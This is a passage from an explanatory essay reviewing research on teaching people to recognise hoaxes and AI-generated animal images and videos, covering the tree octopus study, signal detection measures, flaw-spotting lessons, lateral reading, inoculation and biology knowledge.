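The children may simply have trusted the adults who gave them the task. A reading researcher argues in Shanahan on Literacy's *What tree octopi can and cannot teach us about reading comprehension* (2011) that pupils are less sceptical of a website when a teacher or professor sends them to it, and that believing in a strange octopus does them no harm. Leu told Live Science that nobody had said the information was true, and that the task was to decide whether it was. That is a fair answer for the American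 pupils but not for the Dutch ones, whose first question assumed that the animal existed. Loos and colleagues accept that trust in the teacher made the hoax harder to recognise.

Several of the Dutch children were shocked to have been fooled, because they had taken lessons on judging online information in the past year. The six American pupils who rejected the site had already studied it. Learning about one fake may therefore do little to help children recognise others.

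Neither study tested whether the children would have accepted a website about a real but unlikely animal, so a pupil who rejected every odd animal would have scored perfectly on the tree octopus. Xconomy's *In Defense of the Endangered Tree Octopus, and Other Web Myths* suggests that children are open-minded about far-fetched ideas and should be, because real scientific findings are often just as strange.

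### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a class watches 100 generated animal clips and 100 genuine ones, and then has a lesson on spotting fakes. The table shows two possible results.

| | Fakes accepted as real | Genuine clips accepted as real | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| After, if pupils only become more suspicious | 20 | 40 | 120 |
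| After, if pupils judge better | 20 | 80 | 160 |

In both cases, belief in the fakes falls by two thirds, so a researcher who tested only fakes could not tell the cases apart. But in the first case the pupils have become more sceptical in general, since they now reject most of the genuine clips too and are no better at judging which clips are real.

Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of fakes that people call fake, and *F* the share of genuine clips that they wrongly call fake. *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

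*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The first number, sensitivity, measures how well people tell fakes from genuine clips. The second, the criterion, measures which answer they lean towards, and is negative if they tend to answer "fake". In the example, the suspicious class's sensitivity is 0.59 both before and after the lesson, while its criterion moves from 0.55 to −0.55. In the class that judges better, sensitivity rises to 1.68.

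In a study by Xue and colleagues, untrained Americans who judged everyday clips had an average sensitivity of 0.66 and a criterion close to zero. They were poor at the task but had little bias toward either answer.

### Looking for visual flaws

Much of the public advice on fake animal videos concerns visible mistakes. The State of Maryland's guide *Is That Real?* cites a popular clip of rabbits on a trampoline in which seven rabbits become six. The guide recommends checking whether an animal's colours, size and movement look natural, whether straight lines, such as the edges of bricks or teeth, blur, and whether shadows move on their own. In Popular Science's *AI videos of animals could be dangerous. Here's how to spot them*, the computer engineer Siwei Lyu adds that generated animals may move too smoothly and that their fur or feathers may blur or repeat a pattern.

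Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons meant to help people spot AI-generated images. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the lessons or to none, then asked them to judge 15 pictures, ten of them AI-generated. One group read five tips about common flaws, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections. Another read the same tips with an example picture for each. The other three lessons were a game of finding flaws, practice on ten pictures with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work.

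People who had no lesson spotted 61% of the fakes. Written tips raised this to 69% and illustrated tips to 74%, but the other three lessons made no significant difference. People who practised with feedback spotted 60% of the fakes. They were slightly more confident than people who had no lesson (74 against 68 out of 100), but this difference could be chance.

Other training has made people much more suspicious of genuine pictures. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 people judged whether 16 faces were real or synthetic, then either had a lesson on the flaws in synthetic faces or took a coffee break, and then judged 16 more. After the lesson, the trained group spotted 79% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58% in the other group, but accepted only 63% of the real faces as real, compared with 78%.

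Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found the opposite pattern. Thirty-two US government analysts judged pictures of people before and after a half-hour lesson from an expert. They became better at recognising real photographs, but their improvement at recognising fakes was small and not significant.

| Change due to training, in percentage points | Fakes spotted | Real pictures accepted | Overall, with equal numbers of each |
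|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues, written tips | +7.5 | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated tips | +13.0 | −4.0 | +4.5 |
| The same illustrated tips, two weeks later | +4.9 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Rehman and colleagues | +20.8 | −15.2 | +2.8 |
| Kamali and colleagues | +4 | +14 | +9 |

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real pictures, but their results do not settle this. For the illustrated tips, the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about one point to a fall of about nine in acceptance of real pictures.

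The overall figures apply when half the pictures are fake. If only one face in ten were synthetic, and people judged real and synthetic faces as accurately as they did in Rehman and colleagues' experiment, training would lower overall accuracy from 76% to 65%.

The analysts may have avoided this problem because their lesson included real photographs with flaws from compression and poor focus, which taught them that a flaw does not prove that AI made a picture. Kamali and colleagues measured a rise in sensitivity of 0.36 and no significant change in the criterion. But with so few people, the true gain on real photographs could be from 1 to 28 points. The only clear improvement was also in portraits, perhaps because waxy skin and similar flaws are easy to see in a close-up of a face. A picture of a distant animal, such as a leopard at the far end of a garden, shows much less detail to inspect.

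The benefit of the illustrated tips was no longer statistically significant after two weeks. About a third of the participants had dropped out by then, so a small lasting benefit remains possible. The lesson had also made people less willing to share pictures they correctly identified as fake, but that effect had also disappeared. Kamali's and Rehman's teams tested people only on the day of the training.

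### Whether the flaws are still there

The training experiments published in 2025 and 2026 used pictures from 2024 or earlier. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that a five-minute lesson on the flaws in synthetic faces, with some practice, raised performance above chance. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills spotted only about 31% of the synthetic faces. But those faces came from StyleGAN3, which is much older than the generators that produce today's wildlife clips.

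Training may also help mainly with images from one kind of generator. In Rehman and colleagues' experiment, the lesson raised detection of faces from an older type of generator from 24% to 63%. People without training already detected 93% of faces from a newer type, and the lesson made no clear difference. This is only weak evidence, because the test after the break included just four faces of each type.

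People without formal training did poorly at detecting synthetic imagery in two experiments, even with advice or repeated attempts. Sarfraz and colleagues told participants to rely on visual cues such as continuity of movement and flaws at edges, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. The participants still missed more than half of the clips that Veo 3 had made from written descriptions. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to classify pictures chosen to be difficult. They were 54% accurate and improved little with repeated attempts.

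Some of the advice is already out of date. According to Maryland's guide, most generators produce no more than 30 seconds of video at a time and struggle to keep an animal looking the same from one scene to the next. The creator of the polar bear story seems to have got round the first limit by joining clips together. Wegmann and colleagues recommend teaching people to check skin texture, the edges of faces, and whether the mouth matches the speech, but these checks are of little use for judging an image of a leopard.

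Lessons on flaws could do harm if they make people more confident but not more skilful. Among Xue and colleagues' participants, those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more likely to overestimate how well they judged the clips. This correlation with self-rated literacy does not show that lessons cause overconfidence.

### Checking what other sources say

Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. Researchers call this lateral reading. With a video, it can mean finding out who posted it first, searching for other copies of a frame, or looking up the animal. The method does not depend on spotting visible mistakes, so better generators do not make it obsolete.

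In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high-school teachers in an American city gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and the researchers compared their students with a matched group. Sam Wineburg told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that the study shows how "a modest investment of time" can help students avoid many online traps. A matched comparison is weaker than the randomised experiment Stanford calls it, because the classes may have differed in ways the matching missed.

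*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,278 pupils who took a course on investigating sources and tracing claims to their original context. The pupils came to prefer lateral reading and used it more. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that an online course without live teaching can also teach college students to evaluate sources.

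People who use the method more often do not necessarily form more accurate beliefs. Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and others in which searching online to check misinformation sometimes made people more likely to believe it. They also describe an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which include advice on checking sources. The tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling true news from false, but the effect did not last, and the tips did not help people who made little use of social media.

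The wording of a search could matter a good deal when people check wildlife clips. Someone who searches for "leopard makes friends with dog" may find more generated clips, while a search for what leopards eat is more likely to give the right answer. The second search also corrects the viewer's idea of leopards without settling whether the clip is real. Maryland's guide recommends iNaturalist and eBird for such checks. Both are sensible choices because their users and staff look for errors, although altered photographs have been found in their collections.

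One of the two Dutch children who recognised the hoax had looked up the tree octopus and found an article about children who believe what they read online. PMCSA's *He Uru Kahikatea case study 8* (2023), a lesson plan from New Zealand for pupils aged 10 to 13, uses the same animal to teach lateral reading. The teacher first presents the octopus as a real endangered species. The exercise includes authentic websites as well as spoofs, so pupils also practise recognising reliable information.

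### Explaining the tricks in advance

Inoculation, named after vaccination, shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explains how it works, so that they recognise it later. A lesson on wildlife clips might cover invented experts, imitation security footage and rescue stories with implausibly happy endings. Unlike a warning on a particular video, the lesson would apply to clips that nobody has checked.

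Most research on inoculation concerns written misinformation, but Geissler and colleagues summarise a few studies that are more relevant to images. In one, cues on short videos helped adolescents detect misleading tactics on TikTok. In another, people who learned how someone had manipulated an image were less likely to believe its message. In a third, games reduced the credibility of misinformation more than graphics did, and neither made accurate information less credible. This last result is encouraging because the study checked for general scepticism, but the summary gives no effect sizes or durations.

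Geissler and colleagues also point out that someone who understands the tactics may still not recognise a fake image. Animals pose a further difficulty because genuine clips share many features with the fakes. For example, real security-camera footage of leopards taking dogs looks much like a generated attack. Teaching people to distrust grainy night-time video might lead them to reject a genuine clip that would have corrected their idea of leopards.

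### Knowing the animal

The other Dutch child who saw through the hoax used biology, writing that an octopus "doesn't live in trees" and that such animals live in the sea. Readers of Maryland's guide similarly learn to ask whether an animal's behaviour makes sense. Francisco Sánchez, a zoologist who analysed AI-made wildlife posts with Guerrero-Casado, told Popular Science that schools should teach children from an early age which animals live near them and that, in Spain, "there are no lions here".

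Better image generators do not remove this kind of clue. A generator could give the leopard perfect fur and natural shadows, but its friendliness towards the dog would still be suspicious. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI image detectors, includes a fabricated picture of a giant octopus on a beach. Three AI models correctly classified the picture as fake, and their explanations cited the octopus's implausible size and the way its arms joined its body. The experiment did not involve people, but someone who knew octopuses could use the same evidence.

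But knowledge of one species may not help with another. Viewers of the conservation appeal in Schroepfer's experiment learned that chimpanzees were endangered but did not apply this to gorillas. No school could teach pupils how every animal behaves. General principles, such as "predators rarely spare easy prey", would apply to more clips but have more exceptions.

Those exceptions can mislead people who rely on what they know. The year the tree octopus study was in the news, researchers announced a new purple octopus that looked no more plausible than the fake, according to Shanahan on Literacy. Viewers who had learned that tigers usually have small litters would have had more reason to doubt the genuine film of a tigress with five cubs. Tests of biology lessons, like tests of lessons on visual flaws, should therefore include surprising but genuine clips among the fakes.

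The evidence that biology teaching protects people from synthetic imagery is mostly indirect. The clearest advantage of such teaching is that people learn facts about the animal shown, whether or not they recognise a particular image as fake.

### Teaching and the continued-influence effect

Teaching could prevent false beliefs that corrections only partly undo, because viewers who recognise the leopard clip as fake while watching it may never accept what it implies. But recognising a fake is not always enough, since many people who believed Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings about a deepfake confession still judged the speaker guilty.

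People who notice an extra paw in an image might trust their own discovery more than a warning, so the discovery could be more effective. But neither teaches them how leopards treat dogs.

Viewers can learn the missing fact from biology lessons and searches about the species. In the warehouse-fire experiments, people relied on the false cause much less when they had another explanation to replace it. A viewer who already knows that leopards hunt dogs has the true account before seeing the false one. It may also help to name the error. In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's physics experiment, trainee teachers gave more correct answers after watching an accurate video, but they chose the misconception as often as before.

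Researchers have rarely tested whether any of this teaching changes what people remember or infer weeks later. Geissler and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but asked them only to judge new pictures and not what they had come to believe from the old ones. In a trial on wildlife, researchers could teach some classes about visual flaws, others about lateral reading or misleading techniques, and others about the animals themselves, and leave one group untaught. Some pupils in each group would then watch generated and genuine clips, and all pupils would answer questions about the animals a month later. Comparing pupils in the same group who did and didn't see the clips would show how much the fakes still influenced their answers.
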